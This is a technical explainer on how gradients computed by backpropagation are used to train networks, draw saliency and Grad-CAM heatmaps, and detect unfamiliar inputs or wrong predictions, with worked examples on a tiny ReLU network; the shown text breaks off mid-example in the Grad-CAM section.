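# Gradients as features: visual explanation and other uses of backpropagated gradients in deep networks

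## The three gradients of a trained network

Backpropagation computes gradients, which measure how a neural network's output or error changes when any of the numbers inside the network change slightly. To train a network, engineers repeatedly compute these gradients and use them to adjust the network slightly so that its error falls. Researchers also compute gradients on networks that have finished training. Some turn them into heatmaps that show which regions of an image influenced a prediction. Others use them as numerical features for detecting whether an input resembles the training data or whether a prediction is likely to be wrong.

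A gradient is the list of partial derivatives of one number with respect to many quantities. Each partial derivative is the rate at which the number changes when one quantity changes and the others are held fixed. The input gradient is taken with respect to the network's inputs, such as pixels. The activation gradient is taken with respect to the intermediate values the network computes, and the weight gradient with respect to the parameters that training adjusts.

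### What a classifier computes

An image classifier takes in pixel values and computes a score for each class through a series of layers. Each unit in a layer multiplies its inputs by its own weights, adds up the products (usually with a constant, the bias) and passes the sum through a simple nonlinear function. This function is usually ReLU, which keeps positive sums and replaces negative ones with zero. *Neural Networks and Backpropagation* (Fei-Fei, Adeli and colleagues, 2025) points out that without a nonlinear function, any number of layers is equivalent to a single linear classifier. Its example network takes 3,072 input values, enough for a colour image of 32 by 32 pixels, and computes 100 hidden values and then 10 class scores.

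Networks for images often have convolutional layers, in which a small grid of weights (a filter) slides across the image and produces a weighted sum at each position. Each filter produces its own grid of values, called a feature map, with high values wherever the filter's pattern occurs. *Classification Uncertainty of Deep Neural Networks Based on Gradient Information* (Oberdiek, Rottmann and Gottschalk, 2018) used a small network for handwritten digits with three convolutional layers of 16 filters each, so each layer produced 16 feature maps. A feature map keeps the rough layout of the image, so we can trace a value in the map back to a place in the image.

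The raw class scores at the end are the logits. They can be any size, positive or negative, and the softmax function turns them into probabilities by exponentiating each one and dividing by the total:

$$p_i = \frac{e^{s_i}}{\sum_j e^{s_j}}$$

In an example from *ML Refresher / Softmax Regression* (Kim, 2026), softmax converts the logits 1, −2 and 3 into probabilities of about 0.118, 0.006 and 0.876.

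Training also needs a loss, a single number that measures how wrong the output is. For classifiers this is usually the cross-entropy loss, the negative logarithm of the probability that the network gave to the correct class. If the third class is correct in Kim's example, the loss is 0.13; if the first is correct, it is 2.13. Training doesn't use the number of mistakes as the loss because a tiny change in the weights almost never turns a wrong answer into a right one. The derivative of that number is therefore zero nearly everywhere and doesn't show how to change the weights. The derivative of the cross-entropy loss with respect to the logits is the list of probabilities, with 1 subtracted from the entry for the correct class. With the third class correct, that gives 0.118, 0.006 and −0.124.

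### Working backwards from the output

*Learning representations by back-propagating errors* (Rumelhart, Hinton and Williams, 1986) described backpropagation as two passes through the network. The forward pass computes each layer's values from those of the layer below. The backward pass starts with the derivative of the error at the output, which is easy to write down, and propagates derivatives down one layer at a time. The paper noted that David Parker and Yann LeCun had independently found variants of the algorithm.

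The chain rule of calculus makes this possible. If a quantity *a* affects *b*, and *b* affects *c*, then the derivative of *c* with respect to *a* is the derivative of *c* with respect to *b* times that of *b* with respect to *a*. Nerrise (2026), in *An Exercise in Backpropagation*, summarizes this as "upstream × local". Each step multiplies the upstream derivative, which comes back from later steps, by the derivative of its own operation, and needs no other information about the network. For a weighted sum, the local derivative with respect to an incoming value is its weight, and the local derivative with respect to a weight is the incoming value. ReLU passes the upstream derivative back unchanged if its input was positive and replaces it with zero otherwise. If one value feeds several units, the derivatives coming back from them add up.

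The example network of Fei-Fei and colleagues has 308,200 weights, not counting biases. Estimating the weight gradient by changing each weight slightly and rerunning the network would take 308,200 forward passes. Backpropagation computes every entry exactly with one forward and one backward pass. It also computes the activation gradient in the process, and continuing the calculation one step further, to the pixels, gives the input gradient.

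### A network small enough to work by hand

An example network has two inputs, two hidden units, one output score and no biases. The first hidden unit has weights (1, 0) and the second has weights (1, −1). The score is the first hidden value plus twice the second.

In the forward pass for the input x = (2, 1), the first hidden sum is 1·2 + 0·1 = 2 and the second is 1·2 − 1·1 = 1. Both are positive, so ReLU leaves them unchanged, and the score is 1·2 + 2·1 = 4.

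The score is a weighted sum of the hidden values with weights 1 and 2, so the activation gradient is (1, 2). Both hidden sums were positive, so ReLU passes this gradient back unchanged. The first input has weight 1 in both hidden units, so its derivative is 1·1 + 2·1 = 3. The second input has weight 0 in the first unit and −1 in the second, so its derivative is 1·0 + 2·(−1) = −2. The input gradient is therefore (3, −2). The gradient for each hidden unit's weights is the unit's upstream derivative times the input, which gives 1·(2, 1) = (2, 1) for the first row and 2·(2, 1) = (4, 2) for the second.

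These numbers are easy to check. Raising the first input from 2 to 2.1 changes the hidden values to 2.1 and 1.1 and the score to 4.3, an increase of 3 × 0.1. Adding 0.01 times its derivative to each hidden weight raises the score to 4.25.

Swapping the two inputs, so that x = (1, 2), makes the second hidden sum 1 − 2 = −1. ReLU sets this sum to zero, and no gradient flows back through that unit.

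| | x = (2, 1) | x = (1, 2) |
|---|---|---|
| Hidden sums before ReLU | 2, 1 | 1, −1 |
| Hidden values after ReLU | 2, 1 | 1, 0 |
| Score | 4 | 1 |
| Activation gradient | (1, 2) | (1, 2) |
| Input gradient | (3, −2) | (1, 0) |
| Gradient for the hidden weights | (2, 1) and (4, 2) | (1, 2) and (0, 0) |

The weights are the same in both columns, but the derivative with respect to the second input is −2 in one and 0 in the other, because a gradient describes the network only near one input. When the first input is positive and larger than the second, this network's score is 3x₁ − 2x₂. When the second input is larger, the score is x₁. Starting from (2, 1), raising the second input to 4 lowers the score from 4 to 2, and the score stops falling once the second input reaches 2. Extrapolating from the gradient at (2, 1) would give a score of −2. The zero in the right-hand column can also mislead,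 because lowering the second input from 2 to 0 raises the score from 1 to 3.

*Deep Inside Convolutional Networks* (Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman, 2013) describes a deep network's input gradient as the weights of a linear function that approximates the class score near a given image.

### How to read each gradient

Large entries in the input gradient mark the pixels that, in the words of Simonyan and colleagues, "need to be changed the least to affect the class score the most". The gradient measures how the score responds to small changes in each pixel, not how much the score depends on that pixel overall, as the zero in the table shows.

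The activation gradient gives the same kind of information about internal features. In a convolutional layer, it has one entry for every position in every feature map. Each entry shows how much the score would rise if the feature were slightly stronger at that position. It does not measure whether the feature is present. For example, at x = (1, 2) the second hidden unit has the larger derivative, 2, although its value is zero. *Explanatory Paradigms in Neural Networks* (AlRegib and Prabhushankar, 2022) uses "sensitivity" for both the input and the activation gradient.

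The weight gradient describes the model more than the image. When computed from a loss, it shows how the weights would have to change for the network to fit the input better, since training moves each weight a small step against its derivative. *Gradients as a Measure of Uncertainty in Neural Networks* (2020) therefore treats the gradient's size as a distance between the model before and after such an update, which doesn't have to be carried out. This reading needs some care, though, because each entry is the product of an upstream derivative and an incoming value, so an input with large values can have a large weight gradient even when the error signal is modest.

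### Choosing the number to differentiate

The same network and input give different gradients depending on which number the user differentiates. It can be the logit of the predicted class, the logit of another class, a softmax probability or a loss.

The tiny network can show how much this matters. Give it a second class whose logit is always 0. At x = (2, 1) the first class then has a probability of 0.982, and at x = (1, 2) it has 0.731. Suppose someone wants to compare the two inputs by the size of the weight gradient, meaning the square root of the sum of its squared entries, counting only the hidden weights. The answer depends on the number chosen:

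| Number to differentiate | Size at x = (2, 1) | Size at x = (1, 2) |
|---|---|---|
| Logit of the first class | 5.00 | 2.24 |
| Loss, with the first class as the label | 0.09 | 0.60 |
| Loss, with the second class as the label | 4.91 | 1.63 |

The first input has the larger logit gradient, but the second has the larger loss gradient, by a factor of almost seven, when the predicted class is used as the label. The loss gradient is the logit gradient multiplied by the predicted class's probability minus 1, which is close to zero when the network is confident. Changing only the label makes the loss gradient at (2, 1) about 55 times larger.

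The correct label for a new input is unknown, so computing the gradient of a label-based loss requires a substitute label. Oberdiek and colleagues used the class the network predicted. They interpreted a large gradient as a sign that the network would need major re-learning even if its prediction were correct, and called this "re-learning-stress". *Backpropagated Gradient Representations for Anomaly Detection* (Kwon, Prabhushankar and colleagues, 2020) needs no labels because it uses an autoencoder, a network that compresses an image and then reconstructs it. The loss is the difference between the image and the reconstruction.

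Explaining a network with gradients involves a similar choice between logits and probabilities. Simonyan and colleagues used gradients to generate an image that would score as highly as possible for a given class. They maximized the logit because a softmax probability can also rise when the scores of the other classes fall, which has little to do with what the class looks like. When they maximized the probability instead, the images were less clear.

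### From training to explanation and detection

In 1986 the gradients were used only to adjust weights. Simonyan and colleagues held the weights fixed and carried the derivative back to the pixels, drawing its magnitude as a saliency map, a heatmap of each pixel's importance. They credit a 2010 paper with a similar technique. Other researchers used the sign of the input gradient to build adversarial examples, images with a change too small to see that makes a classifier fail. Grad-CAM brought the activation gradient into use for explanation, as a way to weight feature maps. Researchers took longer to use weight gradients outside training. Kwon and colleagues list a few early uses, such as sorting images by category and judging the quality of distorted ones, before proposing weight gradients for anomaly detection because abnormal images should require more drastic updates to the model. Oberdiek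 and colleagues had used them two years earlier to look for wrong predictions and unfamiliar inputs.

Heatmaps are hard to evaluate, but a detector gives each input a score, so researchers can test how well the scores separate two groups of inputs. AUROC, one of two standard measures, is the chance that a randomly chosen input from one group scores higher than one from the other, with ties counting half. A value of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect. When Oberdiek and colleagues tried to separate correct from incorrect digit predictions, the size of the weight gradient reached an AUROC of 0.978. The network's highest softmax probability, which needs no backward pass, reached the same value to three decimals.

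FPR95 measures a detector at a single threshold, which is how a deployed detector has to operate. *In or Out?* (2023) defines it as the share of out-of-distribution inputs that the detector accepts when its threshold is set to accept 95% of in-distribution inputs (those like the training data). Lower is better, and a detector with no information scores about 95%. Suppose three familiar inputs score 0.9, 0.8 and 0.6, and two unfamiliar ones score 0.7 and 0.3. The familiar input scores higher in five of the six familiar-unfamiliar pairs, so AUROC is 0.83. To accept at least 95% of the familiar inputs, the detector has to accept all three. It then also accepts the unfamiliar input at 0.7, so FPR95 is 50%.

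Some papers swap the roles of normal inputs and anomalies in the second measure. *OOD-RL-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for detectors in reinforcement learning, sets the threshold to catch 95% of the anomalies and counts false alarms on normal inputs. This swap leaves AUROC unchanged as long as the scores also change sign, but it can change FPR95 considerably, so FPR95 figures from the two conventions are not comparable.

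## Maps from the gradient at the pixels

The most direct way to explain a classifier with gradients is to draw its input gradient as a picture. Simonyan and colleagues did this with a convolutional network that they had trained on ImageNet data, 1.2 million labelled photographs in 1,000 classes. For an image *x* and a class *c*, their method has three steps:

1. Run the image forward through the network and take the logit of the class, $S_c$.
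2. Backpropagate from that logit to the pixels. A colour image has a red, a green and a blue value at each pixel, so each pixel gets three derivatives.
3. Take the absolute value of each derivative and keep the largest of the three.

The saliency map at row *i* and column *j* is therefore

$$M_{ij} = \max_k \left| \frac{\partial S_c(x)}{\partial x_{ijk}} \right|$$

where *k* runs over the colours. The cost is one forward and one backward pass, although Simonyan and colleagues averaged the maps of ten cropped and mirrored versions of each image.

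"Deep Inside Convolutional Networks" tested whether these maps locate objects by entering a contest to draw boxes around them. The method took the image pixels where the map was brightest (the top 5%) as examples of the object's colours, and those where it was dimmest (the bottom 30%) as examples of the background's. A segmentation algorithm then extended the object to neighbouring pixels of similar colour, because the map may mark only its most distinctive part. With five guesses per image, the method failed on 46.4% of test images. The winner, which was trained for the task, failed on 29.9%. The map clearly carries information about location, but the segmentation step also contributed to the result.

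A bright pixel marks a place where the logit is sensitive to small changes, but the absolute value removes the sign, so the map doesn't show whether an increase in the pixel's value would raise or lower the logit. In *SmoothGrad*, Smilkov, Thorat and colleagues (2017) found that removing the sign gave clearer maps for ImageNet photographs. They suggest this may be because the same object, such as a ball, can be dark on a bright background or bright on a dark one, and the sign of the derivative differs between the two. Handwritten digits in the usual dataset are always white on black, so the sign is worth keeping there. Smilkov and colleagues also cap the values at the 99th percentile, because a few pixels have such large derivatives that the rest of the map can otherwise look black.

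### Why raw maps look noisy

Raw gradient maps are speckled, and their bright pixels only roughly match the regions a person would pick out. This may be because the network really relies on scattered pixels, or because the derivatives fluctuate so quickly from one image to the next that their values at any single image are partly accidental.

Smilkov and colleagues illustrated the second possibility by moving from an image to a slightly noisy copy that people can't distinguish from it. The network classified every image along the way correctly, but the derivatives for one pixel's three colours changed substantially, even relative to the largest derivative in the image. This example covers one pixel of one image, so it doesn't establish how common the effect is.

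Balduzzi, Frean and colleagues (2017) studied why gradients might behave this way in *The Shattered Gradients Problem*. A ReLU network's gradient jumps wherever a unit switches on or off, as the example in the previous section showed. They built networks with one input, one output and 200 ReLU units per layer, and computed the gradient at 256 evenly spaced inputs. With one hidden layer, the gradient drifted like a random walk, so neighbouring inputs had similar gradients. With 24 layers, it looked like white noise, in which each value is unrelated to the next.

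They proved that the correlation between the gradients at two typical inputs is $1/2^L$ after *L* layers. The gradient is a sum over all paths through the network, and a path contributes only if every ReLU along it is on. Each of two typical inputs turns on half of the units in a layer, and a quarter of the units are on for both. So only half of the units that are on for the first input are also on for the second, and the share of common paths halves with every layer. After ten layers the correlation is about 0.001.

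The proof covers untrained networks with random weights, and Balduzzi and colleagues expected the effect to weaken during training. It is also much weaker in residual networks, where skip connections add a layer's input to its output. They calculated a typical correlation of 0.7 for a 100-layer residual network that scales what each layer adds down to a tenth, and 0.1 for one without the scaling. So the theorem gives a plausible mechanism for noisy maps, but it can't show how much of the speckle in a trained network's map that mechanism causes. *On the Complexity-Faithfulness Trade-off of Gradient-Based Explanations* (2025) also traces the noise to the architecture, particularly ReLU. Training matters too. *Explaining the Saliency Map Sparsity of Adversarially-Trained Neural Networks* (2026) shows that networks trained on adversarial examples have much sparser maps.

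### SmoothGrad: averaging over noisy copies

If derivatives fluctuate over tiny distances, their average over a small neighbourhood should be more informative than their value at one point. SmoothGrad, the method of Smilkov and colleagues, adds random noise to the image *n* times, computes a gradient map for each copy and averages the maps:

$$\hat{M}_c(x) = \frac{1}{n} \sum_{t=1}^{n} \frac{\partial S_c(x + \varepsilon_t)}{\partial x}, \qquad \varepsilon_t \sim \mathcal{N}(0, \sigma^2)$$

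The user chooses the number of copies and the strength of the noise, σ. Smilkov and colleagues recommend a σ of 10% to 20% of the range of pixel values, and they saw little improvement beyond 50 copies. A map made from 50 copies requires 50 forward and backward passes. They compared methods by eye on 200 images, since nobody knows what the correct map is, and found SmoothGrad's maps more coherent than raw gradients. The improvement was largest for objects on a uniform background.

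With enough copies, the signed average is the gradient of the network's average logit over noisy versions of the image. A bright pixel affects this average but may have little effect on the logit of the exact image. A cleaner map also doesn't prove that the removed speckle was meaningless. Smilkov and colleagues left open whether scattered pixels might be central to the network's decision.

The added noise also pushes some pixels outside the range of valid values, as *AdaptGrad* (2024) points out. A fully black pixel, for example, becomes darker than black in half of the copies. The network was not trained on such values, and its gradients there add further noise, which the paper put at up to about 12.6% in a simple experiment.

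### Gradient times input: from sensitivity to contribution

Raw gradients and SmoothGrad measure sensitivity, which can differ greatly from contribution even in a linear model. *Towards better understanding of gradient-based attribution methods for Deep Neural Networks* (Ancona, Öztireli and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of a person's capital after ten years, which is 1.05 times a first investment plus 10 times a second. The derivatives are 1.05 and 10, so an extra dollar is better spent on the second. But if the person invested $100,000 in the first and $1,000 in the second, the first contributed $105,000 of the final capital and the second only $10,000.

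Multiplying each derivative by its input gives these contributions. For an image, the attribution of input *i* is

$$A_i = x_i \cdot \frac{\partial S_c(x)}{\partial x_i}$$

*Not Just a Black Box* (Shrikumar, Greenside and colleagues, 2016) describes gradient times input as a first-order estimate of the effect of setting the input to zero. Computing it still takes one forward and one backward pass. The paper also shows that in ReLU networks it gives the same result as a basic form of layer-wise relevance propagation. That method divides the score among the units of each layer in turn, in proportion to what they passed forward.

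The estimate is exact only for linear models. The two-input network from the previous section computes ReLU(x₁) + 2·ReLU(x₁ − x₂). At (2, 1), its score is 4 and its gradient is (3, −2), so gradient times input gives 3·2 = 6 for the first input and −2·1 = −2 for the second. Setting the second input to zero raises the score by 2, as estimated. But setting the first to zero lowers the score by 4, not 6, because the second hidden unit switches off when the first input falls to 1, and below that the derivative with respect to the first input is 1 instead of 3.

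The method has no settings to tune, but the result depends on which colour the value zero stands for. If zero stands for black, a black pixel always gets an attribution of zero. Smilkov and colleagues note that a map for a black ball on a white background could then never highlight the ball. The maps look sharper than raw gradients, but some of the sharpness comes from the photograph, because an edge between black and white appears in the product even if the gradient has no edge there. A pixel is bright in the map when the product of its value and derivative is large, so a dark pixel there may be a black one that matters.

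Gradient times input can also miss evidence. Shrikumar and colleagues trained a network to recognize DNA sequences that contain both the GATA and CAGATG patterns. Gradient times input failed to mark GATA. Their method, DeepLIFT, which compares each unit's value with its value for a reference input, marked both patterns.

### Saturation and Integrated Gradients

An input can determine the output completely and still have a derivative of zero. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, demonstrate this with the one-input network

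$$f(x) = 1 - \mathrm{ReLU}(1 - x)$$

Its output rises from 0 at x = 0 to 1 at x = 1 and then stays at 1. At x = 2 the ReLU's input is −1, so the ReLU is off and the derivative is 0. The function is saturated, meaning that x has already had its full effect and increasing it further changes nothing. Gradient times input gives 2·0 = 0. SmoothGrad barely helps. With σ = 0.4, which is 20% of the range from 0 to 2, only about 0.6% of the noisy copies fall below 1, where the derivative is 1, so the average derivative is about 0.006.

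Integrated Gradients, the method of Sundararajan and colleagues, averages the gradient along a straight path from a baseline input *x′* to the actual input, and multiplies the average by the distance each input has moved:

$$A_i = (x_i - x'_i) \int_0^1 \frac{\partial f\big(x' + \alpha (x - x')\big)}{\partial x_i}\, d\alpha$$

For an image, the baseline is often black, and the path is then a series of images that brighten from black to the photograph. In the one-input example with baseline 0, the path runs from 0 to 2. The derivative is 1 on the first half and 0 on the second, so its average is 0.5. Multiplying this by the distance, 2, gives an attribution of 1, which equals the whole change in output from f(0) = 0 to f(2) = 1.

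A computer approximates the integral with a sum over evenly spaced points. With five points, at 0.4, 0.8, 1.2, 1.6 and 2, the derivatives are 1, 1, 0, 0 and 0, and the attribution is 2·(2/5) = 0.8. With 25 points it is 0.96. With a single point at the end of the path and a baseline of zero, the formula reduces to gradient times input. Sundararajan and colleagues found that 20 to 300 points usually bring the error below 5%, though they used 100 to 1,000 for a translation network. Each point requires a forward and a backward pass.

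### The axioms

Sundararajan and colleagues chose their method by stating properties that any attribution should have, because they saw no reliable way to test one empirically. When a map looks wrong, the fault may lie in the map or in the network. Their axioms are:

- Completeness: the attributions add up to the output at the input minus the output at the baseline.
- Sensitivity: if the input and the baseline differ in one feature and have different outputs, that feature gets a nonzero attribution. A feature that the function doesn't depend on gets zero.
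- Implementation invariance: two networks that compute the same function get the same attributions, however their layers are built.
- Linearity: if a model is a weighted sum of two others, its attributions are the same weighted sum of theirs.
- Symmetry: two features that play identical roles in the function, with equal values in both the input and the baseline, get equal attributions.

Completeness is the central one. It follows from the chain rule, by which the rate of change of the output along the path is

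$$\frac{d}{d\alpha} f\big(x' + \alpha(x - x')\big) = \sum_i (x_i - x'_i)\, \frac{\partial f}{\partial x_i}$$

Integrating the left side from 0 to 1 gives f(x) − f(x′), and integrating the right side gives the sum of the attributions. In practice, if the computed attributions don't add up to f(x) − f(x′), the sum used to approximate the integral has too few points.

Other paths from the baseline to the input also satisfy completeness. Sundararajan and colleagues proved that the straight line is the only single path that always preserves symmetry, but methods that average over several paths can also satisfy the axioms. Their example is a function that returns the smaller of two inputs, with a baseline of (0, 0) and an input of (1, 3). Integrated Gradients assigns the whole output of 1 to the first input, because it is the smaller one all along the path. The Shapley–Shubik method from economics,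 which averages over the orders in which the inputs could change, assigns 0.5 to each. Sundararajan and colleagues called the choice between the two results "somewhat subjective".

Completeness constrains only the sum of the attributions over all pixels. Ancona and colleagues asked whether the attributions of any group of pixels also add up to the change in output when those pixels are set to zero. They proved that none of the methods they studied, including Integrated Gradients and gradient times input, has this property for groups of every size unless the model behaves linearly. A single number per pixel can't describe how pixels act together. A later theorem shows that complete and linear methods can do no better than guessing on some questions about a model's behaviour.

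A bright pixel in an Integrated Gradients map contributed a large share of the change in score as the whole image moved from the baseline to the photograph. Removing that pixel alone may have a much smaller effect. The sign can also be unreliable. Ancona and colleagues found that all the gradient methods they tested on Inception V3, a large ImageNet network, were poor at predicting whether pixels raised or lowered the score.

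The maps can still expose faults. Sundararajan and colleagues applied the method to a network that predicts how molecules behave, and found that atoms with different neighbours received identical attributions. The cause was an error in the architecture, which didn't fully combine the features of atoms with those of their bonds.

### How the baseline changes the map

The two-input network shows how much depends on the baseline. Suppose its inputs are the brightness values of two pixels, with 0 for black, 1 for grey and 3 for white. The image is (2, 1), and its score is 4.

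| Baseline | Score at the baseline | First pixel | Second pixel | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black (0, 0) | 0 | 6 | −2 | 4 |
| Grey (1, 1) | 1 | 3 | 0 | 3 |
| White (3, 3) | 3 | −3 | 4 | 1 |

The gradient is (3, −2) along all three paths, so the differences come entirely from the baseline. With the black baseline, the first pixel supports the class and the second counts against it, and with the white baseline these roles are reversed. With the grey baseline, the second pixel gets zero because it has the same value as the baseline. All three rows satisfy completeness.

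Sundararajan and colleagues recommend a baseline that contains no signal and scores near zero, and use a black image for photographs. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) calls the zero baseline "often pathological", because black pixels are features too and the attribution mixes a pixel's importance with its distance from black. The dataset's average image is an alternative, but for ImageNet it is a uniform grey that does not resemble a photograph.

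*Spectral Integrated Gradients for Coarse-to-Fine Feature Attribution* (2026) measured how changing only the baseline affects Integrated Gradients on 500 ImageNet images. A map scores higher if the class score rises quickly as the map's brightest pixels are restored and falls quickly as they are deleted. Integrated Gradients scored 0.156 with a black baseline, 0.272 with the average colour and 0.304 with a blurred copy of the image. The blurred copy did best for that network and measure, but it isn't necessarily the right comparison for every question.

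Expected Gradients averages the result over many baselines, usually images from the dataset, instead of relying on one. *FRInGe* (2026) describes this as more stable in practice. The opposite approach is to choose a baseline that fits the question. *Contrastive Integrated Gradients* (2025), which explains how a network classifies microscope slides of tissue, takes its baseline for a tumour slide from slides without tumours, so the map shows what distinguishes the slide from healthy tissue. With an average baseline, the map would instead show how the slide differs from a blend in which the more common class may dominate.

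The path can also be chosen freely. *Guided Integrated Gradients* (Kapishnikov, 2021) replaced the straight line with a path that changes the least important pixels first, which reduced noise outside the object. In the 2026 comparison, the new path raised the score from 0.156 to 0.254 with a black baseline but lowered it from 0.304 to 0.288 with a blurred one.

### Deconvolution and guided backpropagation

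Two older methods produce sharper pictures by changing backpropagation. *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks* (Zeiler and Fergus, 2013) uses a deconvolutional network, or deconvnet, to show which pattern in an image caused a strong value in a feature map. The deconvnet sets every other value in the layer to zero and sends the strong value back towards the pixels. At a pooling layer, which keeps only the largest value in each small neighbourhood, it returns the signal to the original position of that value. At a ReLU it removes negative signals, and at a convolution it applies the same filters flipped.

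One feature map responded strongly to nine image patches that seemed to have little in common, and the deconvnet's pictures showed that it was responding to the grass in their backgrounds. The pictures also revealed flaws in the first two layers of an earlier network, so Zeiler and Fergus used smaller filters at closer intervals, which improved accuracy.

Simonyan and colleagues pointed out that these steps are the same as ordinary backpropagation except at the ReLU. Springenberg, Dosovitskiy and colleagues (2014), in *Striving for Simplicity*, found that the deconvnet failed on their network, which had no pooling layers, and combined both ReLU rules into guided backpropagation. If *z* is the value that entered the ReLU on the forward pass and *R* is the signal coming back from above, the rules are:

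| Method | Signal that continues towards the pixels |
|---|---|
| Backpropagation | *R* if *z* > 0, otherwise 0 |
| Deconvnet | *R* if *R* > 0, otherwise 0 |
| Guided backpropagation | *R* if *z* > 0 and *R* > 0, otherwise 0 |

Only the first rule follows from the chain rule, and Springenberg and colleagues themselves wrote that the other two "do not compute a true gradient". A small example shows the consequence. The network ReLU(2x) − ReLU(x) has two hidden units, but for every x its output equals that of a network with one unit, ReLU(x). Their derivatives are therefore the same, but the altered rules give different results:

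| Network and input | Gradient | Deconvnet | Guided backpropagation |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU(2x) − ReLU(x) at x = 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| ReLU(x) at x = 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| ReLU(2x) − ReLU(x) at x = −1 | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| ReLU(x) at x = −1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

Both altered rules discard the negative signal from the second unit, so the result depends on how the network computes its function as well as on the function itself. They can also discard positive evidence. In the saturation example, 1 − ReLU(1 − x), raising x from 0.5 increases the output by weakening a unit that lowers it. The derivative is 1, but guided backpropagation gives 0 because the signal entering that unit is negative.

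Each method requires one forward and one backward pass, and the only setting to choose is which unit to explain. *Automatic Photo Orientation Detection with Convolutional Neural Networks* (2023) used a variant of guided backpropagation in which a pixel appears only if some path connects it to the output through active units, with a positive derivative at every step. A bright pixel shows that such a path exists, but brightening the pixel may not raise the score, since the discarded negative paths may outweigh the positive ones.

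In the comparison by Smilkov and colleagues, guided backpropagation gave the sharpest maps but tended to fail on uniform backgrounds. It was also the weakest at separating two objects in the same image, such as a cat and a dog. Its maps barely change when researchers replace the trained weights of a network's upper layers with random ones.

### Which methods researchers still use

Raw gradients, SmoothGrad and Integrated Gradients all remain in use. *Interpreting Cosmological Information from Neural Networks in the Hydrodynamic Universe* (2025) applied raw gradients and Integrated Gradients to a network that estimates properties of the universe from simulated images. *Attention Trajectories as a Diagnostic Axis for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) used SmoothGrad with 20 noisy copies of each input to study trained agents. *Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models* (2025) used SmoothGrad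 to clean up maps of how training images influence a prediction, with about 50 copies and 5% to 20% noise, close to the settings originally recommended for the method. *Explainable AI for Geoscientific Regression* (2026) evaluated Integrated Gradients on a simple model of chaotic weather, and describes the explicit baseline as an advantage because it makes clear which question the user is asking.

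Gradient times input is now used mainly as a standard point of comparison and as the one-step case of Integrated Gradients. The deconvnet and guided backpropagation now appear mostly in surveys and histories of the field. *Gradient based Feature Attribution in Explainable AI* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) lists a clear drawback of both methods, which is that they cannot identify evidence against a class.

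Gradient maps are no longer the best way to find the regions that a prediction depends on. *A Good Initialization Is All You Need for Faithful Visual Attribution* (Gu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) includes raw gradients and a form of Integrated Gradients in its comparison, but the best results come from methods that search for important regions by masking parts of the image and measuring the change in score. These methods need no access to the network's weights, but the number of forward passes in a basic greedy search grows with the square of the number of regions, while a raw gradient map needs a single backward pass.

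## How Grad-CAM weights feature maps by their gradients

Pixel-level gradient maps show fine detail, but they often look much the same for different classes. Grad-CAM's heatmaps are less detailed but more clearly linked to the class. Grad-CAM backpropagates the gradient only to a late convolutional layer, where the feature maps respond to patterns such as object parts, and uses the gradient to weight each feature map in the heatmap.

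### Class activation mapping

Zhou, Khosla and colleagues (2015), in *Learning Deep Features for Discriminative Localization*, introduced the method that Grad-CAM generalizes. Class activation mapping (CAM) needs a network with a particular ending. After the last convolutional layer, global average pooling reduces each feature map to its average value, and a single layer of weights turns these averages into logits. Let $A^k_{ij}$ be the value of feature map *k* at row *i* and column *j*, *Z* the number of positions in the map, and $w_k^c$ the weight that connects map *k* to class *c*. Leaving out the bias, the logit is

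$$S_c = \sum_k w_k^c \left( \frac{1}{Z} \sum_{i,j} A^k_{ij} \right) = \frac{1}{Z} \sum_{i,j} M^c_{ij}, \qquad M^c_{ij} = \sum_k w_k^c A^k_{ij}$$

Averaging and weighting are both linear, so they can be done in either order. Computing the class activation map $M^c$ requires no gradient. Its average over all positions is exactly the logit, so each value shows how much its position contributes to the score.

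Many networks of the time lacked this ending and finished with several fully connected layers, in which each unit takes input from every position. Zhou and colleagues therefore removed the last layers of three well-known networks, added a convolutional layer and global average pooling, and trained the modified networks further on ImageNet. The share of images that VGGnet misclassified rose from 31.2% to 33.4%. AlexNet's error rose from 42.6% to 51.1%, though adding two more convolutional layers reduced it to 44.9%.

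### Replacing the weights with gradients

Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016), in *Grad-CAM*, avoided the retraining by using gradients in place of the final layer's weights. The name is short for gradient-weighted class activation mapping, and the method has five steps:

1. Run the image forward, keep the feature maps of the last convolutional layer, and take the logit of the class.
2. Backpropagate from the logit to those feature maps to get the activation gradient.
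3. Average the derivatives over each map to get a single weight for it.
4. Multiply each map by its weight, add up the results, and apply ReLU.
5. Enlarge the result to the size of the image by interpolation.

Steps 3 and 4 are

$$\alpha_k^c = \frac{1}{Z} \sum_{i,j} \frac{\partial S_c}{\partial A^k_{ij}}, \qquad L^c = \mathrm{ReLU}\left( \sum_k \alpha_k^c A^k \right)$$

Grad-CAM requires one forward pass and part of a backward pass. The weight $\alpha_k^c$ estimates how much the logit would rise if the pattern in map *k* were slightly stronger. In a network trained to recognize scenes, Selvaraju and colleagues found that the channels with the highest weights for "bookstore" responded to things like books and shelves, while those with the most negative weights responded to sky, road, water and cars.

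Grad-CAM can start from a number other than a class logit. Selvaraju and colleagues also used it to explain a network that answers questions about images. For a question about the colour of a fire hydrant, Grad-CAM highlighted the hydrant's red lower part for the answer "red" and its yellow cap for "yellow".

Grad-CAM assumes that each channel encodes a meaningful pattern and keeps the layout of the image, as Wall, Wang and colleagues (2026) point out in *Grad-CAM for Vision Transformers*. Transformers have no such feature maps, so using Grad-CAM on them requires further choices.

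### Where the two methods agree

In a network that ends in global average pooling, the formula for the logit multiplies every value $A^k_{ij}$ by $w_k^c / Z$. The derivative is therefore $w_k^c / Z$ at every position, and so is its average. Substituting this for $\alpha_k^c$ gives

$$L^c = \frac{1}{Z}\, \mathrm{ReLU}(M^c)$$

Scaling the map for display removes the factor 1/*Z*, so the ReLU is the only remaining difference between Grad-CAM and CAM. Selvaraju and colleagues report identical localization errors for the two methods on GoogLeNet, which already ends in global average pooling.

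In other networks the derivative can vary across positions. A single average can then give weight to parts of the image that the network cannot use, as Taimeskhanov et al. showed in *CAM-Based Methods Can See through Walls* (2024).

### A worked example

Suppose the last convolutional layer has two feature maps with four positions each. The first map is 4 at the top left and 0 elsewhere, and the derivative of the logit is 0.5 at all its positions. The second map is 2 at the bottom right and 0 elsewhere, and the derivative is −1 at all its positions. The averages are then simply 0.5 and −1, and the weighted sum is

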